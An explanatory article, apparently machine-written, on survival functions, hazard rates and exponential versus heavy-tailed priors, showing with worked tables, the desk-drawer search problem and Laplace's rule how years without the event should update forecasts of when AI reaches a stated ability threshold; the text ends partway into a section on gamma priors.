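# Exponential and heavy-tailed priors for when an event will happen, and what its absence so far says about AI arrival

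## How a forecast of timing is described

Exponential and heavy-tailed priors are two families of probability distribution for the date of an event that has not happened yet. A prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster holds before seeing a given piece of evidence, which here is the passing of time without the event. Engineers use such distributions for machine failures, demographers for marriages and deaths, and people who study artificial intelligence for the date when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Under an exponential prior, the time already waited does not change the forecast of the remaining wait, whereas under a heavy-tailed prior, a long enough wait is a reason to expect a longer remaining wait.

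Suppose a forecaster gave AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and five years later it has not arrived. The forecaster could repeat "50% within ten years", counting from today, on the ground that nothing has happened. They could instead keep the original deadline and still say 50% by that date, or they could lower both figures. The original forecast does not determine which update is right, because it specifies only one point on the forecaster's probability curve, and the update depends on the rest of the curve.

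### From yearly probabilities to a survival function

For example, the forecaster might have assigned five percentage points to each of the ten years and the remaining 50% to all later dates and "never" combined.

| Year | Probability of arrival in this year, as seen at the start | Probability of no arrival by the end of this year | Probability of arrival in this year, given none before it |
|---|---|---|---|
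| 1 | 5% | 95% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 5% | 90% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 5% | 85% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 5% | 80% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 75% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 5% | 70% | 6.7% |
| 7 | 5% | 65% | 7.1% |
| 8 | 5% | 60% | 7.7% |
| 9 | 5% | 55% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 5% | 50% | 9.1% |

The last column holds conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B. After five silent years (years that pass without arrival), the forecaster can cross out the first five rows, which held 25 of the original 100 percentage points. The remaining 75 points cover every outcome that is still possible. Year six has 5 of those points, so the next-year probability, the chance of arrival within the coming twelve months, is 5/75, or 6.7%. Years six to ten have 25 points in total, so the probability of arrival by the original deadline is 25/75, or 33%. The 33% is a fixed-date probability,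 since the calendar date stays the same while the time left before it shrinks.

Statisticians call the third column the survival function, S(t), and the fourth the hazard. S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. Both terms come from the study of deaths, but Rodríguez points out in *Survival Models* that the same methods work for the time until a marriage, a birth or a departure from a job. Either column can be calculated from the other. For separate time steps, Breheny states in *Hazard functions* that S is the product of the chances of non-arrival in each year so far. In the table, 0.95 × 0.947 × 0.944 gives 0.85 at the end of year three.

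When time runs continuously, the hazard becomes a rate h(t), the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Write f(t) for the probability density of arrival at time t. Then h(t) = f(t)/S(t). Since f is the speed at which S falls, h is also the speed at which the logarithm of S falls. Adding up those falls from the start, where S(0) = 1, gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

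The integral is the cumulative hazard, which Rodríguez describes as the sum of the risks faced so far. Survival drops to one half when this sum reaches ln 2, about 0.693. Every forecast of "50% within ten years" therefore implies the same cumulative hazard over the decade. Such forecasts can differ only in how the hazard is spread within the decade and what happens afterwards.

The product and the integral agree closely when the steps are short. At a constant rate of 0.1 per year, the probability of survival over ten years is 34.9% with yearly steps (0.9¹⁰), 36.6% with monthly steps, and 36.8% with the exponential formula. For the same reason, a rate differs slightly from a yearly probability. A constant rate of 0.0693 per year gives a 6.7% chance of arrival in any one year, and the gap widens as rates rise.

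The median remaining time is the further wait by which arrival is as likely as not. It equals the time S takes to fall to half of today's value. At the start, the forecaster's median is ten years. After five years without arrival, S is 75%, so the median remaining time is the wait until S reaches 37.5%. The table stops at 50%, so two forecasts that match in all ten rows can still give different medians. If the forecaster keeps putting five points on each year after the tenth, S reaches 37.5% twelve and a half years from the start, and the median remaining time is seven and a half years. If they think that a missed first decade would point to a very hard problem, and put only one point on each later year, the median remaining time is seventeen and a half years.

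A median is usually safer to quote than an average, because the average wait is infinite for some distributions and undefined when the event may never happen. Rodríguez gives the example of marriage. Some people stay single for life, so the survival function levels off above zero and the whole population has no mean age at marriage, but there is still an age by which half have married. A forecaster who initially put 10% on "AI never arrives" should put 10/75, or 13%, on it after the five years without AI. The forecaster's ordinary hazard for year six is 5/75, or 6.7%, while the hazard assuming that AI will arrive some day is 5/65, or 7.7%. Rodríguez notes that forecasters can estimate only the ordinary hazard directly from observation, since an event that is merely late looks the same as one that will never come.

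### Three kinds of tail

The tail of a distribution covers very late dates, and its shape depends on the long-run hazard. Three forecasters could all give AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years but assume different hazards. The first forecaster's hazard starts at zero and rises by about 1.4 percentage points a year. The second's stays at 6.9% a year. The third's is 1/(10 + t), which falls from 10% a year at the start to 5% by year ten. If AI has not arrived after five years, all three will put the current hazard at close to 7% a year, but they will put the chance of arrival in the next ten years at 75%, 50% and 40%, respectively.

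Human lifespans behave like the first forecast. Breheny plots the hazard of death by age using American deaths in 1960. After infancy, the hazard stays low for decades and then climbs steeply. In old age the rise is roughly exponential, so a person's expected remaining life gets shorter with each birthday. When a hazard rises without limit, S falls faster than any exponential, so the tail is thin.

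Radioactive atoms are the standard case of a constant hazard. An atom of a given isotope has the same chance of decaying in the next minute whether it formed a second ago or a million years ago. Putting a constant h into the formula gives S(t) = exp(−ht), the exponential distribution. Probability theorists call it memoryless because the time already elapsed does not affect the distribution of the remaining wait. Rodríguez warns that it is probably too simple to be useful in applications on its own, and it serves mainly as a point of comparison in forecasting.

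Books in print show the third pattern. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), a paper on the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures, opens by asking which of two books is likely to go out of print first, one that has been in print for three years or one that has been in print for three hundred. Most people would name the younger. One simple model that fits this intuition sets the hazard at 1/t, where t is the book's age in years. The rate is then 0.33 per year for the three-year-old book and 0.0033 per year for the three-hundred-year-old one, and the median remaining time in print always equals the book's current age.

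A hazard that declines toward zero, as this one does, produces a heavy tail. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, define a heavy tail by comparison with the exponential. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the ratio of S(t) to exp(−μt) has no upper bound as t grows, for every positive rate μ, however small. The third forecaster's curve, S(t) = 10/(10 + t), meets this definition. Even an exponential with a hazard of only one in a thousand per year has fallen well below it by year 10,000. The constant-hazard forecast and the 1/(10 + t) forecast give 71% and 67% survival at year five and meet at year ten, so a decade of data would hardly distinguish them. At year one hundred, however, the first leaves a chance of about one in a thousand that AI has still not arrived, and the second leaves one in eleven.

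Nair and colleagues also caution that other fields use "heavy-tailed" to mean a Pareto distribution, an infinite variance or a falling hazard, which are different properties. The definition concerns only late dates, so a heavy-tailed forecast may have a hazard that rises for years before it falls. *Residual Lives, Hazard Rates, and Long Tails*, a chapter from a draft of the same book, uses the wait for a subway train as an example. At first, each minute of waiting shortens the expected remaining wait, because the train has a timetable. Long after the scheduled time, a breakdown is the most likely explanation, and each further minute increases the expected remaining wait.

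### Known and unknown rates

The phrase "a constant hazard rate" can describe two states of knowledge, which causes much confusion about timing forecasts. Suppose two forecasters each say that AI has a 7% chance of arriving next year, and that the yearly chance is constant. The first treats the 7% as a known property of the process, like the measured half-life of an isotope. The second thinks the yearly chance is either 13%, if the problem is fairly easy, or 1%, if it is hard, and considers the two equally likely, which averages to 7%.

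The two forecasts are identical for the first year and then diverge. The first forecaster learns nothing from a year without the event and says 7% again. The second forecaster's estimate drifts down from 7%, because a year without the event is more probable if the problem is hard, so each such year shifts belief toward the 1% case. This can happen without any slowdown in AI research. Ord makes the same point with a radioactive sample of unknown half-life: "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." The sample's atoms are no more stable after a year without a decay than before.

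A falling hazard in someone's forecast may therefore mean that they believe progress is getting harder, or only that they are unsure how hard it is. A falling hazard also does not guarantee a heavy tail. The second forecaster's yearly chance can never go below 1%, the lowest value they allowed, so in the long run their forecast behaves like an exponential with a 1% yearly chance. *Residual Lives, Hazard Rates, and Long Tails* proves more generally that any mixture of finitely many exponentials has a falling hazard and a light tail. A mixture of exponentials has a heavy tail only if it gives some probability to rates arbitrarily close to zero.

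Forecasters can reasonably treat a rate as known when they have data on many comparable cases. Physicists have watched enormous numbers of identical atoms decay. Actuaries have life tables built from millions of deaths, and Ord observes that after seeing such a table, one more person's survival to a given age changes the estimate very little. There is no such record for AI arrival, which will happen at most once under any given definition. A forecaster who gives a single yearly chance for it, without a spread of possible values, is claiming to know a rate that is hard to know.

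### What counts as arrival

All of these quantities assume that an observer can tell whether the event has happened. Rodríguez's notes introduce the subject as the study of waiting times until "a well-defined event". Deaths and radioactive decays meet that condition easily, but the arrival of AI needs a definition. Here it means the first system that meets a named threshold, and forecasters have named many. Some ask when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people now do fully remotely. Surveys of AI researchers have asked when unaided machines will accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other thresholds concern effects on the world, such as a doubling of the rate of scientific and technological progress, or AI powerful enough to take over from humanity if its goals were wrong.

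These thresholds may be reached in different years or even different decades. If reaching one threshold implies having reached another, the harder one must have the higher survival function at every date. Someone who gives the harder threshold a 30% chance within ten years may therefore agree completely with someone who gives the easier one a 50% chance over the same period.

Some researchers think one version of the event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), has already happened. AGI is the usual name for AI with the breadth of human ability. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), argues that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (reprinted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California,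 where the four work, connects their argument to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass as human in a text conversation. The argument relies on behaviour, and a critic can reply that good answers from a system built to predict text are weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answers from a person.

Whether the event has happened yet depends on how it is defined. If current systems count as AGI, there is no probability of arrival next year left to compute. If the event is the replacement of nearly all remote work, it has not happened yet. A forecaster therefore has to choose a definition before making the forecast. A forecaster who adopts a stricter definition each time a system meets the current one will keep recording years without AGI, but those years will not be evidence about the original question.

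A precise threshold can also cause problems. Whether AI can replace 99% of remote jobs may depend on a handful of jobs that law or custom reserves for people, which is probably not what anyone wanted to forecast. A looser threshold, such as "dramatic changes to civilisation", is closer to what matters for planning, but observers may disagree for years about whether the world has crossed it. The date of arrival is then itself uncertain, and a year near the threshold only partly counts as a year without arrival.

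The wait also needs a starting point. In the opening example it began when the forecaster spoke, and only the five years since then count as new evidence, because the original 50% should already have taken earlier failures into account. Someone who builds a prior from the history of the field has to go back further. AI research is usually dated from the summer of 1956, when Dartmouth College hosted a workshop whose organisers had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in their proposal. On that count the field had gone seventy years by 2026 without arrival, for any threshold that current systems do not meet. If the hazard is constant and known, the starting date does not affect the forecast, but if it is constant and unknown, an earlier or later start changes the forecast.

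## What a year without the event changes

A forecaster who has written down a survival function needs one more formula to update it. Let T be the unknown date of arrival, t the time that has already passed, and D some later date. The forecaster wants the probability that T falls no later than D, given that it falls later than t. By the definition of conditional probability, this is the chance of arrival between t and D, which is S(t) − S(D), divided by the chance of no arrival by t, which is S(t):

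P(T ≤ D | T > t) = (S(t) − S(D)) / S(t) = 1 − S(D)/S(t).

Setting D to a calendar date gives the fixed-date probability, and setting it to t + 1 gives the next-year probability. The new median date is the D that makes the formula equal one half. In the opening example, S was 75% after five years and 50% after ten, so the formula gives 1 − 0.50/0.75, or 33%, as before.

On a graph, the forecaster cuts off the part of the curve that lies in the past and scales up the rest until it totals 100%. Sornette and Knopoff, in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, use the same rule for densities and divide the original density at t + t′ by S(t) to get the density of a further wait t′. Every later date is scaled up by the same factor, so the later dates keep their likelihoods relative to each other. If year eight was twice as likely as year thirty at the start, it is still twice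 as likely after five years without the event.

The rule covers only the fact that the event has not happened. A year also brings new systems, failed projects and published results, which may make a forecaster more optimistic by the end of it. The calculations below exclude this separate evidence.

### What holds for every prior

As t grows, S(t) falls or stays level while S(D) does not change, so the ratio S(D)/S(t) can only rise or stay level. Years without the event can therefore never raise the probability that it happens by a fixed date D. They leave that probability unchanged only if the prior gave the years just passed zero probability, or if the forecaster was already certain of arrival by D. Someone who said 50% by a ten-year deadline, and still says 50% by the same deadline after five years without the event, has made a mistake, unless they ruled out those five years from the start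 or have learned something else since.

The median date, when S falls to half of S(t), cannot move earlier either. As S(t) gets lower, so does half of it, and S takes longer to fall that far. *Stochastic comparisons, differential entropy and varentropy* (2021) gives the formula for any percentile. If F(t) = 1 − S(t) is the probability of arrival by t, the remaining wait has probability p of being at most F⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)S(t)) − t. A year without the event therefore moves every percentile date later or leaves it unchanged.

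The same paper shows, however, that if the density has one peak, the most likely date stays the same until it passes. After that the density only falls, so the most likely date is always the present, even if the median is decades away.

Whether a year without the event makes the remaining wait longer or shorter depends on the prior. The wait shrinks by eight months if the median date moves four months later, and grows by a year if the median date moves two years later.

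### Four priors with the same median

Suppose four forecasters all put the median ten years away but use different priors. Three of the priors appeared in the earlier comparison of tails. The exponential has a constant hazard, the Lomax a falling one and the Weibull a rising one. The fourth prior, the lognormal, is new here.

- **Exponential.** S(t) = 2^(−t/10). The hazard is 6.9% a year at all times.
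- **Lomax with α = 1 and β = 10.** S(t) = 10/(10 + t). The hazard is 1/(10 + t), which falls toward zero. This is the Pareto-type curve that a constant but unknown yearly chance can produce.
- **Weibull with shape 2.** S(t) = 2^(−(t/10)²). The hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the time elapsed. In the Weibull family, a shape above one means a rising hazard, a shape of exactly one gives the exponential, and a shape below one means a falling hazard.
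- **Lognormal with σ = 1.** The logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve centred on ln 10, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 3.7 and 27 years. The hazard starts at zero, peaks at about 8.4% a year after six years, and then falls toward zero.

| Prior | Next-year probability at the start | After 5 silent years | After 20 silent years | Median remaining time after 5 silent years | After 20 silent years | Probability of arrival by year 10, after 5 silent years |
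|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 10 years | 10 years | 29% |
| Lomax | 9.1% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 15 years | 30 years | 25% |
| Weibull | 0.7% | 7.3% | 25% | 6.2 years | 2.4 years | 41% |
| Lognormal | 1.1% | 8.0% | 6% | 8.6 years | 12 years | 34% |

After five years without the event, the four forecasters give similar probabilities that it will happen in the next year. After twenty years without it, the Weibull forecaster's probability is almost eight times the Lomax forecaster's, although both have seen the same evidence.

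The last column shows that all four forecasters should lower their probability for the original deadline from 50% to between 25% and 41%. Only the exponential forecaster can still give a 50% chance of the event happening within ten years from today.

The priors differ even more at late dates. At the start, the Lomax forecaster is 90% confident that the event will happen by year 90, and five years without the event push that date back to year 140. The exponential forecaster's date moves from year 33 to year 38, and the Weibull forecaster's moves only from year 18.2 to year 18.9.

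The next-year probability depends on the hazard over the coming twelve months, so it rises when that hazard rises. The median remaining time, m, depends on the hazard all the way from now to the median date. The cumulative hazard over that stretch always equals ln 2. As time passes, the forecaster loses some hazard at the near end, at the rate h(t), and has to make it up at the far end, where the rate is h(t + m). For each silent year, the median date therefore moves later at a rate of

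h(t) / h(t + m) years.

In each year without the event, the median date moves later at a rate equal to the current hazard divided by the hazard at the median date. Subtracting one from this ratio gives the yearly change in the median remaining time. For the exponential, the two hazards are equal, so the median date moves one year later per year and the median remaining time stays at ten years. For this Lomax prior, the hazard at the median date is always half the current hazard, so the median date moves two years later per year. For the Weibull after five years without the event, the ratio is 0.45, so the median date is moving later by a little over five months a year.

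The lognormal forecaster's median wait first shrinks and then grows. It is shortest, at about 8.5 years, after three and a half years without the event, and passes ten years again during the twelfth year. The probability of arrival in the next year keeps rising until about year six. Between years four and five, both that probability and the median wait therefore increase, because the hazard is still rising but will have fallen by the median date.

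A similar rule applies to the average remaining wait, when it is finite. *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* (2021) sets out a chain of implications used in reliability engineering, including that if the hazard always rises, the average remaining wait always shrinks. The converse does not hold, because the average can shrink for a while even if the hazard dips.

### How much depends on the tail

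Seismologists have argued over the same choice of prior. In 1989, Davis, Jackson and Kagan used a lognormal distribution and found that the longer a fault has been quiet, the longer the expected time until its next earthquake. This is surprising because strain builds up on a fault between earthquakes, which would seem to bring the next one closer.

Sornette and Knopoff showed that the expected remaining wait can shorten or lengthen as time passes without the event, depending on how the distribution's tail compares with an exponential. It shortens for a Weibull with shape above one and lengthens for a Weibull with shape below one. For the lognormal, it shortens at first and lengthens later. *Statistical Features of Earthquake Temporal Occurrence* describes the lengthening pattern for earthquakes, treats it as equivalent to a falling hazard, and calls it paradoxical given the build-up of strain.

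If the wait has an upper limit, the expected remaining wait can shrink as time passes, even under a power-law distribution. Sornette and Knopoff assume such a distribution for the intervals between earthquakes, with a shortest interval of 1 unit and a longest of 100. After a wait of 10 units, the limit barely changes the forecast. After 90 units, the next earthquake must come within ten more, and it is about equally likely at any point in that time. From then on, each further unit without an earthquake shortens the expected remaining wait.

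They warn that no finite record can establish such a limit, because a longer interval might always turn up later. Estimating the tail is hard even for earthquakes, which recur. The arrival of AI has no earlier intervals to measure, so a forecaster has to justify the tail by argument. The tail determines how the forecaster should update if AI has still not arrived after a long time.

### The desk with eight drawers

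The four priors above assume that AI will arrive eventually. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) examines searches in which there may be nothing to find. In its main example, someone searches for a letter in a desk with eight drawers. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in the desk, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any drawer. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time and finds each one empty.

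Each drawer starts with a 10% chance. The remaining 20% can be pictured as two more drawers that the searcher cannot open. After i empty drawers, 10 − i equally likely places are left, and 8 − i of them are in the desk. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* writes out the two formulas:

P(letter in the desk) = (8 − i)/(10 − i)

P(letter in the next drawer) = 1/(10 − i)

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
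|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

With n drawers and an initial probability L that the letter is in the desk, the probability that it is in the desk after i empty drawers is (n − i)/(n/L − i), and the probability that it is in the next drawer is 1/(n/L − i). If L is 1, the first probability stays at 100% however many drawers turn out to be empty. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes, who is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl and smashes them in turn. Similarly, a forecaster who gives "never" a probability of zero will keep it at zero however long the event fails to happen.

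The probability that an event ever happens and the probability that it happens in the next interval matter for different decisions. Falk and colleagues describe a geneticist waiting for a phone call that his dean might make between ten and eleven. By half past ten, he correctly thought the call was less likely to come at all, but he had also become more reluctant, again correctly, to put another bottle of flies to sleep, because a call in the next few minutes would ruin the inspection. For AI, the chance that it ever arrives matters for whether to prepare at all, and the chance that it arrives in the next year matters for what has to be ready now.

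#### What the students got wrong

Falk and colleagues gave 61 American students two problems with the same structure, one about the desk and one about a bus. In the bus problem, there is a 60% chance that the bus is still running this late, and if it is, it is equally likely to come in any of the next six five-minute intervals. Some versions asked for numbers and others only for the direction of change. No student gave a fully correct set of numbers. Only 12 of the 61 saw that the total chance falls while the chance for the next step rises.

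Two-thirds of the answers kept one quantity fixed. In 43 of the 122, the student left the total probability at its starting value. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" These students treated the probability as a property of the desk rather than a description of what the searcher knows. Several compared the search to a lottery or to the sex of successive babies. All of them had met some statistics, and Falk and colleagues suspect that they had over-learned the lesson that earlier coin tosses don't affect later ones. A forecaster makes the same error by repeating an old probability that an event will happen by a fixed date after years have passed without it.

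In another 38 answers, the student kept each remaining drawer at 10% and subtracted ten points from the total for each empty one. That gives 10% for the desk after seven empty drawers, when the correct figure is 33%. These students ruled out the searched drawers but did not scale up the probabilities of the rest. The same mistake in the opening example would give 25% for years six to ten instead of 33%.

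The researchers then drew a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. Eighteen of 54 new students solved this version. In a later group of 109 students, 73 found the chance for the next drawer and 48 found the total. But nobody in either group then solved the bus problem. Falk and colleagues suggest that locked drawers are easy to picture as part of a desk, while the bus story has nothing comparable to represent a bus that has stopped running. "AI never arrives" is similarly hard to picture on a calendar, so people may easily repeat the mistake in timing forecasts.

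#### Years instead of drawers

The essayist Gwern, who put a transcript of the chapter on his website, replaced the drawers with years. Suppose that in 2000 someone thought there was a 90% chance that AI was possible, and that if it was, it was equally likely to arrive at any time up to 2100. After t years without AI, the chance that it will arrive by 2100 is (100 − t)/(111.1 − t). This falls slowly at first, to 87% in 2026 and 82% in 2050, and then quickly, to 47% in 2090 and 8% in 2099. The chance that it will arrive in the next year rises from 0.9% in 2000 to 1.6% in 2050 and 8% in 2099.

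Under this prior, fifty years without AI lower the chance that it will ever arrive by only eight points, to 82%, because half of the possible dates are still ahead. The absence of AI so far is therefore weaker evidence that it will never come than critics sometimes claim. It would be stronger evidence under a narrower prior once the most likely dates had passed. If the same forecaster had used a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, the chance of eventual arrival would also be 82% in 2050, but by 2070 it would be 17%, compared with 73% for the uniform prior.

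In the desk problem, the chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises because the searcher never opens the same drawer twice. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded searcher who forgets which drawers have been opened and picks one at random each time. Each failure then lowers both the chance that the letter is in the desk and the chance that the next attempt will find it. After seven failures, there is still a 61% chance that the letter is in the desk, but the next attempt has only a 7.6% chance of finding it, down from 10% at the start. The absent-minded search is a step-by-step version of an exponential prior with some chance that the event never happens. A forecaster who expects the next-year probability to rise needs a reason to think that each year's research reduces the work remaining, rather than being another draw with the same odds.

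### Adding a chance of never

The same correction applies to any prior. Suppose each of the four forecasters puts 10% on "never" and uses their original curve for the other 90%. If S₀(t) is the original survival function, the new one is S(t) = 0.1 + 0.9 S₀(t). After t years without the event, the probability that it never happens is 0.1/S(t).

| Prior, with 10% initially on never | Chance of never after 20 silent years | Next-year probability after 20 silent years | Silent years until never reaches 50% |
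|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 31% | 4.6% | 32 |
| Lomax | 25% | 2.4% | 80 |
| Weibull | 64% | 8.9% | 18 |
| Lognormal | 31% | 4.2% | 34 |

The Weibull forecaster, who expected AI to become more likely each year, is the first to conclude that it will probably never arrive. That prior gave little probability to arrival after year twenty, so "never" soon becomes the better explanation for a long wait without AI. The Lomax forecaster, who allowed for very long waits, reaches the same conclusion only after eighty years without AI. Once the probability that AI never arrives passes 50%, the median remaining time no longer exists, because there is no date by which AI is at least 50% likely to have arrived.

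Allowing even a small initial chance that AI never arrives also makes the Weibull forecast fall eventually. The probability of arrival in the next year climbs to about 12.7% around year fourteen, then drops to 8.9% by year twenty and 0.6% by year thirty. The forecaster still believes that the hazard is rising if AI is coming, but by year thirty they are 98% sure that AI is not coming.

A forecaster can also give "never" some probability without intending to. Ord points out that if the cumulative hazard levels off, the event has a positive chance of never happening. Under the Lomax hazard, 1/(10 + t), the total grows without limit, so AI arrives eventually. A hazard of 10/(10 + t)² also starts at 10% a year, but its total over all future time is exactly 1, so the survival formula gives a probability of exp(−1), or 37%, that AI never arrives. Ord notes that this probability grows as time passes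 without the event, and in this example it reaches 61% after ten years without AI.

### Why a forecaster can expect to revise downward

A forecaster who follows these rules knows that their probability that the event happens by a fixed date will probably be lower next year. This can look like a bias, because someone who knows they will lower a figure later should apparently lower it now.

The objection leaves out the possibility of arrival. An entry on the forum LessWrong, *conservation of expected evidence*, gives the condition that a consistent forecast has to meet. If E is a possible observation, D₁ the change in the forecast when E occurs, and D₂ the change when it does not, then

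D₁ · P(E) = −D₂ · P(not E).

Under the Lomax prior above, the forecaster starts with a 50% probability that AI arrives by year ten. There is a 1 in 11 chance that AI arrives in the first year, which would raise that probability to 100%, and a 10 in 11 chance that it does not, which would lower it to 45%. The expected gain is 1/11 × 50 points and the expected loss is 10/11 × 5 points, which are equal. The forecaster therefore has no reason to lower the 50% in advance, even though a small drop is much more likely than a large rise.

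If the probability of arrival by a fixed date is p and the probability of arrival in the coming year is a, a year without arrival should lower p by a(1 − p)/(1 − a). For the four priors, the first such year lowers the 50% probability to 45% (Lomax), 46.4% (exponential), 49.5% (lognormal) and 49.7% (Weibull). A forecaster whose probability barely changes after a year without arrival may therefore be consistent, provided they thought arrival in that year was very unlikely.

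In *What's BLUF?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that a consistent forecast needs only the martingale property, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value. The participant is replying to a common supposition that a rational forecast should move up and down like a symmetric random walk, which would make a run such as 10%, 9%, 8% suspicious. If an event has a deadline and is fairly unlikely to happen in any one month, the martingale property implies that the forecast should fall steadily while the event has not happened. For example, if someone gives a company a 10% chance of failing within ten months, with the risk spread evenly, the figure should drop by about a point for each month the company survives.

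The probability of a fixed event must equal the average of its possible values a year later, weighted by how likely each is. The probability of arrival within the next twelve months can still rise every year, as with the Weibull, or fall every year, as with the Lomax, because it refers to a different twelve months each time. The median date need not balance in this way, but the average date must if it is finite. For example, the exponential forecaster initially expects arrival after 14.4 years on average. A first year without arrival raises this to 15.4 years, while arrival during that year would lower it to about half a year. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 14.4 years.

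Checking a forecaster for bias requires counting the questions where the event has happened as well as those still open. Suppose someone makes eleven independent forecasts like the Lomax one. On average, one of the events happens in the first year, and the other ten forecasts drop from 50% to 45%. Anyone who looked only at those ten would see only downward revisions and might conclude that the forecaster had been too optimistic every time. AI arrival is a single question that is still open, so repeated downward revisions to its forecast are not, by themselves, evidence that the original forecast was biased.

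## Why an unknown yearly chance produces a heavy tail

Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is one of two kinds. In the fast world, researchers are already on the right track, and AI has a 30% chance of arriving in any year. In the slow world, a hard problem remains, and the yearly chance is 2%. The forecaster considers the two equally likely, so the probability that AI arrives in the next year starts at 16%.

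A year without AI has a probability of 70% in the fast world and 98% in the slow one. The forecaster therefore started with a 35% probability on "fast world, no arrival this year" and 49% on "slow world, no arrival this year". After such a year, only these two possibilities remain, so the probability of the fast world is 35/84, or about 42%. The probability of arrival in the next year is now 0.417 × 30% + 0.583 × 2%, or 13.7%. The forecaster can repeat the calculation after each further year without AI.

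| Silent years | Probability of the fast world | Next-year probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | 42% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 27% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 16% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 3% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Each year without the event multiplies the odds of the fast world against the slow one by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. The median remaining time rises from 6 years at the start to 26 years after five years without the event.

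The size of the fall depends on how unsure the forecaster is about the yearly chance. If m is the average yearly chance across the possible worlds and V is its variance (the average squared distance from m), a year without the event lowers the next year's probability by V/(1 − m). Here both worlds are 14 percentage points from the average, so V is 0.14², or 0.0196, and the fall is 0.0196/0.84, or about 2.3 percentage points.

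After twenty years without the event, the probability that it happens in the next year levels off at about 2%, so the tail is exponential. A heavy tail requires some probability on rates arbitrarily close to zero, as in the priors below.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered the case where every yearly chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Call the unknown chance p. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n failures the forecaster's belief in each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. To make the beliefs total 1, multiply by n + 1. The probability of success on the next trial is the average of p under these beliefs:

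∫₀¹ p (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2).

In *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt also give an argument that goes back to Thomas Bayes and needs no calculus. Someone rolls a billiard ball along a table and marks where it stops. They then roll n more balls, and all stop to the right of the mark. The n + 1 balls form a row with n + 2 places where another ball could stop, counting the two ends. All the places are equally likely, and only one is to the left of the mark, so the next ball has a 1/(n + 2) chance of stopping there.

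The probability of success on the next trial starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 after one failure, 1/12 after ten and 1/72 after seventy. The probability of n failures in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1), which simplifies to 1/(n + 1), a heavy tail. After n failures, the median further wait is n + 1 trials, one more than the wait so far.

Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and put the odds of another one at about 1.8 million to one. Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt object that even without modern astronomy, he should have considered "the sun always rises" especially likely, instead of treating it as one point among infinitely many. They also note that other priors are equally defensible descriptions of ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, for example, puts more weight near 0 and 1, and after n failures it gives a 1/(2n + 2) chance of success on the next trial. After ten failures that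 is 4.5%, while Laplace's rule gives 8.3%. Laplace's rule also starts at 1/2, which is very high for an unprecedented event such as AI arrival, as *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* describes.

#### The length of a trial

Laplace's rule counts trials, but a period of time can be divided into trials of any length. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with two seismologists, Ada and Byron, whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. Ada treats the decade as one trial and calculates a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. Byron treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%.

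They disagree because they started with different beliefs about earthquakes. Ada's prior probability of a quiet decade was 1/2, while Byron's was 1/11. A forecaster who chooses a trial length for Laplace's rule is choosing a prior for the rate, often without realising it.

Sevilla and Erdil first try a prior on the rate that stays the same whether time is in days or years, which requires a density proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the rate. This works once at least one event has occurred. If there have been none, the prior leaves infinite weight on rates near zero, and the formula gives the absurd result that the event is certain not to happen. They therefore add one "virtual success", which gives the same answer as letting the trials in Laplace's rule become infinitely short. After T years without the event, the probability that the next t years also pass without it is

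1/(1 + t/T) = T/(T + t).

After seventy years without the event, for example, the chance that it happens in the next ten is 1 − 70/80, or 12.5%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely. If there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short, the rule will overstate the chance that the event happens soon.

The choice of prior matters less when there are past events to count. Sevilla and Erdil compare the 1/λ prior with Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. Using only the last three such earthquakes, the 1/λ prior gives 62% and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. Using fourteen earthquakes back to 1906, the 1/λ prior gives 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives about 60%. AI arrival has no past events to count, so the choice of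 prior continues to matter however long the wait.

### A gamma prior on the rate

In continuous time, forecasters often describe an unknown rate with a gamma distribution. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density at rate λ is proportional to

λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ).

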